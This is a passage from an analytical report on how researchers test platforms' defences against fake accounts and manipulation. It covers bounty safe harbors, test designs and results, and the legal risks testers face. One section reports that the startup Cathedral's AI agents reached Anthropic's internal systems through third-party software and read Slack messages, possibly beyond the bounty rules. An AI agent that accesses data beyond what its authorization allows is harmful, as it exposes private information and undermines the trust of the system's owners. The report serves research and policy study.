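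She would lose that protection if the platform sent her an unambiguous written demand to stop and she received and understood it. The department would regard her as unauthorized from then on. This is a realistic risk, since Facebook sent the New York University team a cease-and-desist letter over Ad Observer. After such a letter, she would have to rely on the good-faith clause, where the meaning of "flaw" and "any harm" would matter a great deal.

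### Cathedral and Anthropic

The boundaries of a safe harbor can be unclear even when a security company tests a firm with a published program. Four former staffers of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a security startup, in 2026. That October, it announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's program for outside researchers, and that the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and HR. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

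Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but not its source code, its models or customers' conversations with them. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, as Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

The two companies disagreed about whether Cathedral had kept to the rules, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, not disclosing everything it had done, and exaggerating the implications for national security. It also said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools. Cathedral replied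 that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

Cathedral may have found a serious problem and also broken the rules. Under the rules Anthropic posted in May, testers must avoid the content of communications stored on its systems unless they come across it by accident. Reading Slack messages seems to break that rule, although a tester may need to see something sensitive to show how much a weakness exposes. Anthropic also could not necessarily give permission to test the outside software it used, because other companies made it. The Iowa courthouse testers had the same problem because their client did not control the whole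 building.

Both companies have a stake in what they are judging. Investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies are paying it for security work, so an alarming report is good advertising for it. Anthropic would prefer a mild report, and its own rules let it decide whether a researcher acted in good faith.

### More reports than people to read them

The procedure also depends on someone at the company having time to read the reports. Many programs struggled with this in 2026, because AI tools made reports easy to produce without making them much easier to handle.

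On October 1, Google's bounty program for open-source software stopped accepting reports of product flaws. Google attributed the change to a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not ..." (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in early 2027.

Curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in most phones and cars, closed its bug bounty on February 1 after months of junk reports. By April, according to its founder's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk had stopped, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Around 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI tools became common. In a later post, *The pressure*, he wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, and that he was spending almost all his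 days on them and thinking of cutting his hours. In another post, *ignore the slop*, he wrote that every report curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

So Google was still receiving mostly junk reports in October, while curl had been receiving mostly competent ones since spring. Money may explain part of the difference, because people have less reason to send curl a worthless report now that curl doesn't pay for them. Better tools must also have helped. But competent reports also created a shortage of people to fix the flaws they describe. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, has paused new submissions. In Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne attributes the pause to a change in the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix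 them. As a result, the Node.js project lost the funding for its own bounty, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

HackerOne has coped better, partly by using AI itself. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that third-quarter submissions were up 130% on the year before. AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing the clear-cut ones, and the company checks identities before anyone can submit to a bounty program. In October, it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Lee runs operations at HackerOne, so he has reason to present the figures well, but they suggest that a large, well-funded intermediary can keep up when a small volunteer team can't.

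A platform that invited manipulation tests would have a harder version of this problem. A curl developer can check a report by running the demonstration attached to it. If someone reports that 60 of her 100 fake accounts stayed up for a month, the platform would have to look up each account in its records or repeat the test. AI agents also make the tests easy to run, so an open invitation could bring in many fake accounts along with the reports about them. A platform would therefore have good reason to limit who may take part, and HackerOne's identity checks are a useful precedent.

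### Where a manipulation test differs

The table sets the steps of the ordinary case against a live test of a platform's defenses.

| Step | Ordinary software flaw | Manipulation test | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The flaw is in code, and programs commonly exclude tricks played on people | The flaw lies partly in people, such as users and moderators who fail to spot a fake | Changes the rules |
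| Authorization | The owner can permit tests of its own systems | The owner cannot consent for its users | Defeats it for tests that reach strangers |
| Minimum proof | One working demonstration is enough | The result is a rate, which takes many accounts to measure | Changes the rules |
| Report and fix | A patch removes the flaw | There may be no patch | Changes the rules |
| Publication and payment | The owner rarely earns anything from the flaw | The owner may profit from inflated activity | Changes the rules, especially on who decides |

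Consent is the most serious of these. A security safe harbor works because the owner of a system can turn an intrusion into permitted research by agreeing to it. Bounty rules mostly avoid the issue of users' consent by keeping testers away from other people's accounts, which is why the researcher with the invoices opened two of her own. A manipulation tester can do much the same if her accounts respond only to one another. If they talk to strangers, the platform can still promise not to sue her, but it can't consent to the deception on the strangers' behalf. The security model doesn't resolve consent for those tests, so researchers need to look elsewhere, such as to the ethics of experiments on people.

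Platforms rely on users to report suspicious accounts and on moderators to judge them. A test that keeps strangers out leaves out the users' reports, so it may make the platform look worse than it is. The comparison with security testing still holds, because researchers learn a lot about software from security programs that also leave people out of scope. But the rules should require researchers to state which defenses they tested, or readers will mistake a result about automated detection for one about the whole platform.

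The minimum-proof rule needs the most rewriting. One exposed invoice is enough to prove that a website has a flaw, but one surviving fake account proves almost nothing, because even a platform that catches 95% of fakes will miss some. The researcher needs a sample, and a small one gives an imprecise estimate. If the platform removes 5 of her 20 accounts, the standard 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 9% to 49%. With 200 accounts and 50 removals, it narrows to about 19% to 32%. Both intervals assume that the platform catches each account independently, which may not be true on X, where one suspension can lead to the suspension of linked accounts.

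Using more accounts gives a better measurement but burdens the service more, whereas in software testing a single demonstration is usually enough to prove a flaw. A workable rule would require researchers to justify the number of accounts in advance and not exceed it. Payment would also have to change, because a bounty for each surviving account would reward people for flooding the platform. Any payment should be for the study as a whole, much as Anthropic pays once for flaws with a common cause.

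A disclosure deadline can work without a patch if it runs from the first report, as CERT's 45 days did. IBM's method of counting the days from the fix would not work, because manipulators will adapt when a platform adjusts its detectors, so nobody can declare the problem fixed. Checking the platform's response would take more work, however. A platform can delete the accounts or posts named in a report and leave the weakness alone, as TikTok did when it removed only the posts that testers had reported. Only a second test would show whether anything else had changed.

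The last mismatch is that platforms may profit from the activity being tested. They sell advertising, and fake accounts can add to the activity they sell it against. A software maker may be slow to repair a flaw, but it rarely makes money from it. This difference is limited, because advertisers want to reach real people, and Meta would hardly remove hundreds of millions of fake accounts a quarter if it simply profited from them. Software makers once had poor incentives too, and deadlines improved them. Still, a company that might gain from the activity under test should not be the only judge of the tester's good faith, and it should not be able to delay publication until it chooses to confirm the result. The rules of one current bounty program give the company both powers, and with them a good deal of control over research into ordinary software.

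## How have outsiders tested platforms, and what did they find?

Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have tested platforms' defenses for years without a legal safe harbor, and mostly without permission. They have limited the harm by using bland content or keeping the public out of their tests, but these precautions also limit what their results can show.

### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research center in Riga, has run the longest series of tests. In six tests since 2019, its researchers bought fake engagement, such as likes and comments, from commercial providers and recorded how much of it stayed online.

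*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered four inauthentic accounts each on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte, 28 in total. It published 126 non-political posts from these accounts and paid ten providers to promote the posts, which received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares.

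Hardly anyone else had a reason to look at these posts, so nearly every account that liked or shared one was fake. The team identified 30,011 such accounts and could then count how many of them were removed. Most outsiders could never run that many accounts themselves. The drawback is that the money went to manipulators.

After five weeks, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, the highest rate in the series. The table compares the results with those of the 2024 round, which Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) published under the same title.

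| Platform | Accounts removed, 2024 | Accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| X | 50% | 82% | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| YouTube | 2% | 55% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
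| TikTok | 3% | 4% | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% |

The 50.4% is an unweighted mean across platforms, so VKontakte counts as much as Facebook regardless of how many of the fake accounts each hosted. It doesn't mean that half of the 30,011 accounts disappeared. Without VKontakte, the mean falls to about 43%.

The comparison with 2024 also needs care, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put that year's average at 13%, but the figure published at the time was 15%. The six rates for 2024 add up to 92, which gives 15.3 when divided by six and 13.1 when divided by seven. The later team probably counted Bluesky as a zero, although nobody had tested it in 2024.

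On the six platforms in both rounds, the average rose from 15% to 50%. VKontakte accounts for almost half of that rise and YouTube for another quarter. The researchers could not establish why VKontakte improved so much, though they thought it might fit a wider effort to strengthen digital control. The other five also improved, from an average of 18% to about 40%. The 2025 team waited five weeks before checking the accounts, compared with four in 2024, but the extra week can hardly explain so large an increase.

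The size of a test may affect how much the platforms catch. The 2024 round involved 44 posts and €58 of purchases, and Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk suggested that it had probably escaped detection because it was so small. The next round used about three times as many posts and bought about four times as much engagement, and the platforms caught more. They may have improved their defenses, or they may find larger purchases easier to spot. Two rounds are too few to separate these explanations, so a catch rate measured at one scale may not apply at another.

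Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its likes and comments. Bluesky deleted 55% of the fake accounts but left all their engagement in place, and VKontakte deleted nearly all of them but left 70% of the engagement. The Bluesky posts would have looked as popular to readers as before. If the harm comes from false popularity, the share of engagement left in place (the last column of the table) matters more than the share of accounts removed.

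After five weeks, the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, presumably ones that were still active, and checked them five days later. No platform had removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts. Facebook removed the largest share, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already removed the most accounts before the reports, so their remaining ones were probably the hardest to recognize, and ranking platforms on this measure alone would be unfair. But reports should be most useful when automatic detection has failed, and these led to few removals.

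TikTok was the only platform that agreed to discuss the results. It cited its improved removal of fake engagement as evidence that its enforcement was working. It then removed the fake engagement from the posts the researchers had shown it, but not from the others. Either TikTok could recognize fake engagement once someone pointed it out, or it took the researchers' word for it.

The team also ran AI-generated advertisements on five platforms and bought fake comments for them. Instagram received more than three times as many comments as the team had paid for, X about a quarter, YouTube about a fifth, Facebook less than 1%, and TikTok none. The ads drew 206,234 views, which the team expected to come naturally. Their content was harmless, but they must have reached many real people, whereas the obscure posts in the main test had reached hardly anyone.

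The manipulation was cheap by any of the report's figures, but those figures are inconsistent. The summary gives €252 as the cost of the advertising test. The main text gives €252 as the cost of engagement on ordinary posts, and lists a further €130 for views and likes and €121 for comments in the advertising test. Those two sums total €251, so the summary may be right. Neither version matches a third figure, about $230 for ten cryptocurrency payments to the providers. The comment totals for ordinary posts and for ads, 17,553 and 17,442, are also so close that the researchers may have counted some comments twice.

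The paper also gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in a table. It describes TikTok and Instagram together as weaker performers, which fits the higher figure better. Either figure is well below TikTok's 99.85% in 2024, so TikTok did improve.

The experiment is weaker evidence about AI agents because commercial providers mostly supply simple accounts that like and repost on request. The researchers did automate the writing and publishing of posts with AI on all seven platforms, but this is much simpler than an agent that argues with people. They also bought equal engagement for AI-generated and human-made posts. It arrived faster on the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. They interpreted slow delivery as a sign that the platform was resisting, although the provider might just have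 been slow.

For more sophisticated accounts, they relied on Cyabra, a company that detects fake profiles. It examined 3,622 profiles discussing Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classified 22% as inauthentic. Cyabra only observed the profiles, so any fakes it failed to detect would be among the other 78%.

The purchases revealed some of what the providers' other customers were promoting, because the same accounts work for many clients. Most of the content was commercial, including cryptocurrency scams. But on every platform except Instagram, some accounts amplified political or military content, including praise of China's armed forces on four platforms. Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably trace only four of the ten payments. It estimated that one provider, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in roughly two years.

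### Eight platforms and the word "test"

In the summer of 2024, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame ran a direct but very restrained test of AI-run accounts. For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), they built a bot that posted material from OpenAI's models on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn, then checked for about seven weeks whether anyone flagged or removed it.

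Facebook suspended the team's first three accounts but not the fourth. Instagram did the same, and each suspension also cut off access to Threads. The other five platforms took no action. Radivojevic and colleagues concluded that all eight had failed to detect and stop the bot. This seems harsh on Facebook and Instagram, which each caught three of four accounts. It is also unfair to Reddit, where the researchers acknowledge that the bot broke no rule.

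The team strictly limited its tests for ethical and legal reasons. The posts contained little more than the word "test", and on Reddit they appeared only in a private forum the team had created. The bot never liked, shared or replied to anything. The team consulted the university's ethics board and wrote that more realistic posts would require an interdisciplinary team to manage the possible harms.

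The word "test" looks the same whether a person or an AI model writes it, so the study could not show whether platforms recognize AI writing. Users had no chance to grow suspicious of the bot, and moderators on Mastodon had little reason to look at it. The study also could not show whether a bot becomes easier to catch once it talks to people. The sample was also tiny. If a platform misses the only account in a test, its true catch rate could be anywhere from zero to about 97%, at the 95% confidence level.

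The study is good evidence that an automated account that posted almost nothing could last for weeks on major platforms in 2024. It provides little evidence about what would happen to a manipulative account, and both the AI models and the platforms' defenses have changed since.

### Advertisements withdrawn before they run

Testers can use ads to check how a platform handles rule-breaking content without publishing it. Some platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, say they review ads before showing them, so a tester can submit an ad that plainly breaks the rules, wait for the decision, and withdraw the ad if the platform approves it. Global Witness, a campaign group, has used this method before elections in several countries.

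Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate power, ran one of these tests shortly before Germany's election in February 2025. The ten German-language ads it submitted to Meta and X contained AI-generated images and hateful claims about Muslims and Jews, and some called for violence. Swindle (2025) reported in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* that X approved all ten and Meta approved five. Ekō canceled the ads before anyone could see them. Most of the content was probably recognizable as illegal in Germany, according to heise's *Before the election*.

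Meta rejected the other five ads because they might count as political or social-issue advertising, and did not identify them as hate speech or incitement. These rejections are therefore weak evidence that Meta can recognize hate speech. Meta replied that its systems had disabled the advertiser's page before the company learned of the research, and that it checks ads before and after they go live.

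TikTok gave a similar answer in October 2024, after it approved four of eight Global Witness ads containing threats or false claims about the US election. According to Fortune (2024), TikTok said the ads had passed only the first stage of moderation. The companies have a point, because a tester who withdraws an ad on approval cannot tell whether later checks would have caught it. Counting approvals alone would also have made YouTube look no better than TikTok. YouTube approved half of the ads in the same test but would not run them until the advertiser supplied formal identification, according to Philstar's *TikTok, Facebook approve ads with US election disinformation, study says* (2024).

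Meta also objected to that test's small sample, which it called "not reflective of how we enforce our policies at scale". The objection is fair, because a result of five approvals out of ten, as in Ekō's test of Meta, is consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Chance cannot easily explain all the differences between tests, however. In June 2024, X rejected all 16 ads that Global Witness aimed at Irish voters before the EU elections and suspended the group's accounts, according to eNCA's *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*. Eight months later, X approved all ten of Ekō's ads. YouTube caught 14 of the 16 Irish ads, but earlier in 2024 it had approved every ad in a test before India's election. X may have weakened its review, or it may handle false voting information better than hate speech, or English better than German. A single test is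 therefore a poor guide to how a platform performs in another country or on another subject.

Repeating a test in the same country is more informative. In August 2022, Facebook approved every false election ad that Global Witness submitted in Brazil. After the group told Facebook and repeated the test, between 20% and 50% of the ads still got through, according to *Summary of findings* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group behind Ad Observer. Cybersecurity for Democracy joined Global Witness for a US test later that year. The university's ethics board decided that the test was not research on human subjects.

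Some journalists have let their test ads run. In November 2025, a Reuters reporter's ads for an implausible investment ran on Facebook and Instagram for a week and reached more than 20,000 users' feeds, according to Nation's *How Meta’s 'Trusted Experts' helped me run scam ads on Facebook*. Running the ads answers the objection that later checks would have caught them, but it also exposes the public to them. Reuters also told Meta that some of its approved advertising partners had offered to break the company's rules. Meta deleted its directory of partners and put some of them under review, according to BestMediaInfo's *How Meta’s AI tools and partners enabled scam crypto ads on Facebook*.

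In another test, Reuters submitted a financial ad in both Britain and Australia. Meta approved it in Britain, where it ran briefly before Reuters withdrew it. In Australia, Meta blocked it and asked for proof that the country's financial regulator had authorized the advertiser, according to a Reuters story on LexisNexis. Meta attributed the block to improvements in its Australian verification process. The comparison covers only one ad in each country, but it suggests that Meta had a stronger safeguard that it was not using everywhere.

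Advertising tests also miss payments made outside a platform's advertising system. *Pay to Say* (2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, went undercover and offered TikTok influencers money to promote congressional candidates without disclosing the payment. NewsGuard reported that 35% agreed. According to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026), 21 of 60 influencers showed interest, which corresponds to the 35%, and nine of those 21 explicitly agreed to hide the payment. The test provides evidence about the influencers, whom NewsGuard deceived, but very little about TikTok's ability to catch them.

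Meta has invited at least one team to look for advertising abuse. *From UI to Code* (2026) describes software that checks whether mobile apps display ads according to the rules. Testing it on live apps would have generated false views and clicks, which amounts to ad fraud, but Meta accepted the researchers into its bug bounty's Specialized Abuse Track and authorized them to detect abuse. They examined 2,047 apps that use Meta's advertising software and flagged 383 apparent violations. Meta has evidently accepted that outsiders may sometimes need permission to do something its rules forbid, though this work did not involve fake accounts.

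### Archives and real campaigns

Researchers can test a platform without creating anything by reporting suspicious material they find on it. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, the research institute Political Capital and the fact-checking site Lakmusz monitored three platforms. They found a Facebook page that had run 121 ads promoting five AI-generated videos, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026). Meta classified all 121 as political, a category it had said it would no longer sell in the EU.

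Political Capital also reported 15 ads to Google that were substantially identical to ones Meta had already removed. Google removed none of them, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap*. These reports made it possible to compare how two companies judged nearly the same content, without anyone having to create test ads. TikTok received a report about a network of 105 accounts and found no violation, but did not explain why. The monitors could not tell whether TikTok had investigated properly.

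Consumer groups have used the same method on a larger scale. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they reported nearly 900 ads that they suspected of breaking EU law, and the platforms took down 27%, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. Some of the remaining ads may have been legal, so the figure doesn't show what share of illegal ads the platforms catch.

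Advertising archives let researchers search for violations systematically. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou searched the archives of Meta, Google and TikTok for candidates and parties in Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election. They told Tech Policy Press they had found that platforms were still selling political ads despite announcing bans. They could not get the data they needed from X. Archives also cover only paid content, so they would not help researchers find a network of fake users.

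The companies also control what their archives contain. Internal Meta documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025) describe an effort to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". The effort began in Japan, where regulators were considering stricter checks on advertisers. Meta's staff eventually found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared.

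Meta said removing these ads was genuine enforcement, according to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*. The removals probably protected some users, but if a company cleans up first where outsiders are likely to look, its archive will make the whole platform seem cleaner than it is.

Watching a real campaign can also reveal effects that a detection test cannot. Researchers at Clemson University followed a Russian campaign's false stories about Ukraine's president from social media to Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, explain that such campaigns now mostly try to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. A platform could remove most of a campaign's accounts and still be too late to stop people from searching for its stories.

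### Testing without the public

Testing a recommendation system with research accounts, as TheirTube does, doesn't disturb other users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes audits in which bots or people play a scripted user. These audits can show what TikTok recommends to a teenager, but not whether TikTok can detect a manipulator, because the scripted user isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

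A simulation can include manipulators without deceiving anyone or putting anyone at risk. Outsiders cannot copy a platform's detection system into the synthetic networks that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose, but a platform can include its own in a simulation. In 2020, John Ahlgren and colleagues at Facebook described a simulation in which bots, kept apart from real users, played roles such as scammers and their targets on the company's real software. A platform could use such a system to estimate what share of manipulators it catches, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's figure.

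Simulations also need believable users, and the evidence on whether AI can stand in for people is mixed. In 2024, Joon Sung Park of Stanford and colleagues built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But answering a survey is very different from arguing online or deciding whether to report a suspicious account.

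In 2025, Nicolò Pagan and colleagues asked nine openly available AI models to imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and tried several ways of making the imitations more realistic. Software could still distinguish the results from human writing, especially by their emotional tone, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Today's best models are far more capable and may do better. But simulated users who are calmer than real ones could make a manipulation campaign look less effective than it would be with real users, or its accounts easier to spot.

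Volunteers avoid this problem because they are real people. Before the eight-platform study, Radivojevic and two colleagues put people and AI bots together on a closed server. The participants knew that both were present but correctly told them apart only 42% of the time. People who aren't expecting bots would presumably do worse. However, the experiment couldn't test Facebook's or X's defenses because it ran on a private server.

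Volunteers can also share what they see on a real platform, as Ad Observer's users did. They consent to take part, and researchers don't have to plant anything in their feeds, but they may not resemble the people manipulators target.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it measures | Whom it touches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased engagement | The share of known fake accounts and activity that a platform removes | Few users if the posts are obscure | Accounts that converse or persuade |
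| Harmless automated posts | Whether a quiet bot survives | Almost nobody | Detection of manipulative content and behavior |
| Ads withdrawn on approval | The first review of paid content | The platform's reviewers | Later checks and all unpaid posts |
| Ads that run | Review before and after publication | Everyone who sees the ads | Unpaid posts |
| Reports of real content | The platform's response to complaints | People whose content the researchers report | Fakes that the researchers don't recognize |
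| Advertising archives | Violations among the ads a platform discloses | Nobody new | Ads missing from the archive and all unpaid posts |
| Audits with research accounts | What a platform recommends to a type of user | Almost nobody | Whether the platform catches manipulators |
| Consenting volunteers | What people see, or whether they recognize bots | Only people who agreed | People who don't volunteer, and usually the platform's detection |
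| Simulation | How attackers and defenses behave under chosen assumptions | Nobody | Real users' reactions and, for outsiders, the real detection system |

None of these tests has measured how often platforms catch AI agents that talk to real users, the accounts that most worry Schroeder, Cha and colleagues. The University of Zurich team ran such accounts on Reddit, but it was studying persuasion. To measure detection, researchers would need many accounts and weeks of real conversation, which would raise the legal and ethical problems that most of the designs in the table avoid.

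## What legal risks does a researcher run?

A researcher who opens accounts to test a platform faces legal risk before the accounts post anything, because opening an account means accepting the platform's terms of service.

### Contract and suspension

Users must accept these terms as written or not use the platform. Platforms reserve the right to change the terms at any time and to bar anyone from the site, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Facebook's terms purport to bind even former users, so a researcher could not escape them by closing her account first. X's developer agreement adds separate Automation Rules for anyone who automates an account.

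Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. The platform can sue, but it has to prove a loss to win much money. Suspending a researcher's accounts costs it almost nothing, so researchers should expect that penalty.

In a letter of October 2020, Facebook gave Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, whose New York University team ran the Ad Observatory project, until the end of November to shut down the project's plug-in, Ad Observer. It did not disable their accounts until August 3, 2021. Facebook said the plug-in had collected information about people who never agreed to share it, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already on their public ads. Facebook soon conceded that the order had not required the suspensions, but left them in place. On August 5,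 after that concession, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Although privacy was a weak reason for that decision, it is a serious reason for having the rules. The FTC order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a university researcher used a personality quiz to gather data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle the FTC's case. In 2022, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million after outsiders harvested the details of more than 500 million users. A platform that lets outsiders collect data may have to pay for what they do.

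The Knight Institute accepts that platforms are obliged to protect this data, but argues that the law can separate good uses from bad ones, as US health privacy law does when it lets researchers use medical records under set conditions. It also describes how Facebook sent Gizmodo a cease-and-desist letter over a tool its journalists had built to study Facebook's friend recommendations. Privacy can hardly explain that letter, because the tool kept all data on users' own computers unless they chose to share some.

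Platforms can object that a live test adds fake accounts to a service whose users expect to meet real people, and that their staff cannot tell the researcher from a manipulator until she identifies herself. This is a stronger argument than privacy, because a live test does not have to collect much data.

### X's suit against its critics

Platforms threaten researchers more often than they sue them. Reddit announced legal demands against the Zurich team in 2025. But X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that publishes critical reports about social media. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) describes the dispute. In February 2023, CCDH reported that ten accounts Elon Musk had reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. CCDH had collected the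 accounts' posts with an automated tool, which X's terms prohibited. X sued that July, alleging that CCDH's reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case against CCDH in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". His reasoning on the contract claim, which Goldman explains step by step in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, matters most to other researchers. X had to show a loss that CCDH could have foreseen when it accepted the terms in 2019. The advertisers left because of what CCDH published, and X could not recover that kind of loss without bringing a defamation claim. X also wanted compensation for its staff's time, but the judge found it implausible that collecting 9,615 public posts from ten users would require much repair work.

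X's claim under the CFAA failed too. A company that sues under that law normally has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judge counted only technological harm toward that amount, so X's investigation costs didn't qualify.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Cindy Cohn of EFF said free-speech law protects "anyone who scrapes publicly available websites" and publishes newsworthy results (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). Goldman thought the ruling "felt like a one-off" and doubted that another judge would reach the same result on different facts. His reading seems safer because the ruling depended so much on how little CCDH had collected.

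X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case in the fall of 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Even if CCDH wins, its case will only partly help live testers. A platform embarrassed by a low catch rate would have the same trouble as X in recovering lost advertising revenue. But Breyer reasoned that CCDH would have expected to pay for breaches that could harm the platform. Platforms ban fake accounts because they consider them harmful, so a tester could foresee that staff would spend time tracing hers. She might have to pay for that time, though it would cost far less than tens of millions of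 dollars.

X has since tried to avoid having to prove its losses. Since November 15, 2024, its terms have set damages for anyone who breaks them to view or collect more than a million posts in 24 hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says X's New Terms of Service Will Stifle Independent Research* (2024) links the change to X's defeat in the CCDH case. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the clause charges $15,000 per million posts and makes those responsible "jointly and severally liable", so X could demand the whole sum from any one member of a team. Courts can refuse to enforce a preset sum that works as a penalty.

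The clause threatens researchers who monitor X on a large scale, but it poses little risk to those who run live tests. CCDH's 9,615 posts were less than 1% of the daily threshold of one million posts. Fifty test accounts would each have to view 20,000 posts in a day to reach it. X could, however, write a similar clause that charges for each fake account.

Where the case is tried could matter more. X's terms of service, in force since October 9, 2026, normally require users outside Europe to take disputes to Texas courts (ConductAtlas, *X Terms of Service*). CCDH benefited from a California statute that lets a judge quickly end a suit aimed at speech on a public issue and makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. Texas has a similar statute, but the federal appeals court there decided in 2019 that it does not apply in federal court. EFF (2024) also argued in CCDH's defense that California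 law voids contract terms that chill speech on matters of public interest, and a Texas judge might not apply that rule.

Even a researcher who wins in court can be badly hurt by the cost of the defense. Media Matters, another watchdog that X has sued, says it has spent millions of dollars defending itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). It had persuaded a judge to stop X from pursuing lawsuits against it in Ireland and Singapore, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask. Few university labs could afford to defend lawsuits in three countries.

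### When does breaking the rules become hacking?

The CFAA punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the authorization they have. For years, some platforms and prosecutors argued that anyone who broke a website's terms had violated this law.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either is or is not entitled to enter a computer, or a part of it such as a file or database. A person who is entitled to enter does not violate the CFAA by doing so for a forbidden purpose.

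However, the Court declined in footnote 8 to decide whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a limit in a contract or policy. On a platform that anyone can join, most of the restrictions on a tester are written policies. The Knight Institute points out that a platform could reword a ban on automated data collection as a ban on access by anyone who collects data automatically. The Institute also considers it unclear whether someone who signs up under a fictitious name has passed through a gate that was down.

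*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the closest precedent for research accounts. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. They and other researchers and journalists sued the government in advance because they feared prosecution. A federal judge in Washington found that breaking a public website's terms of service would not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the two no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling is encouraging for testers, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

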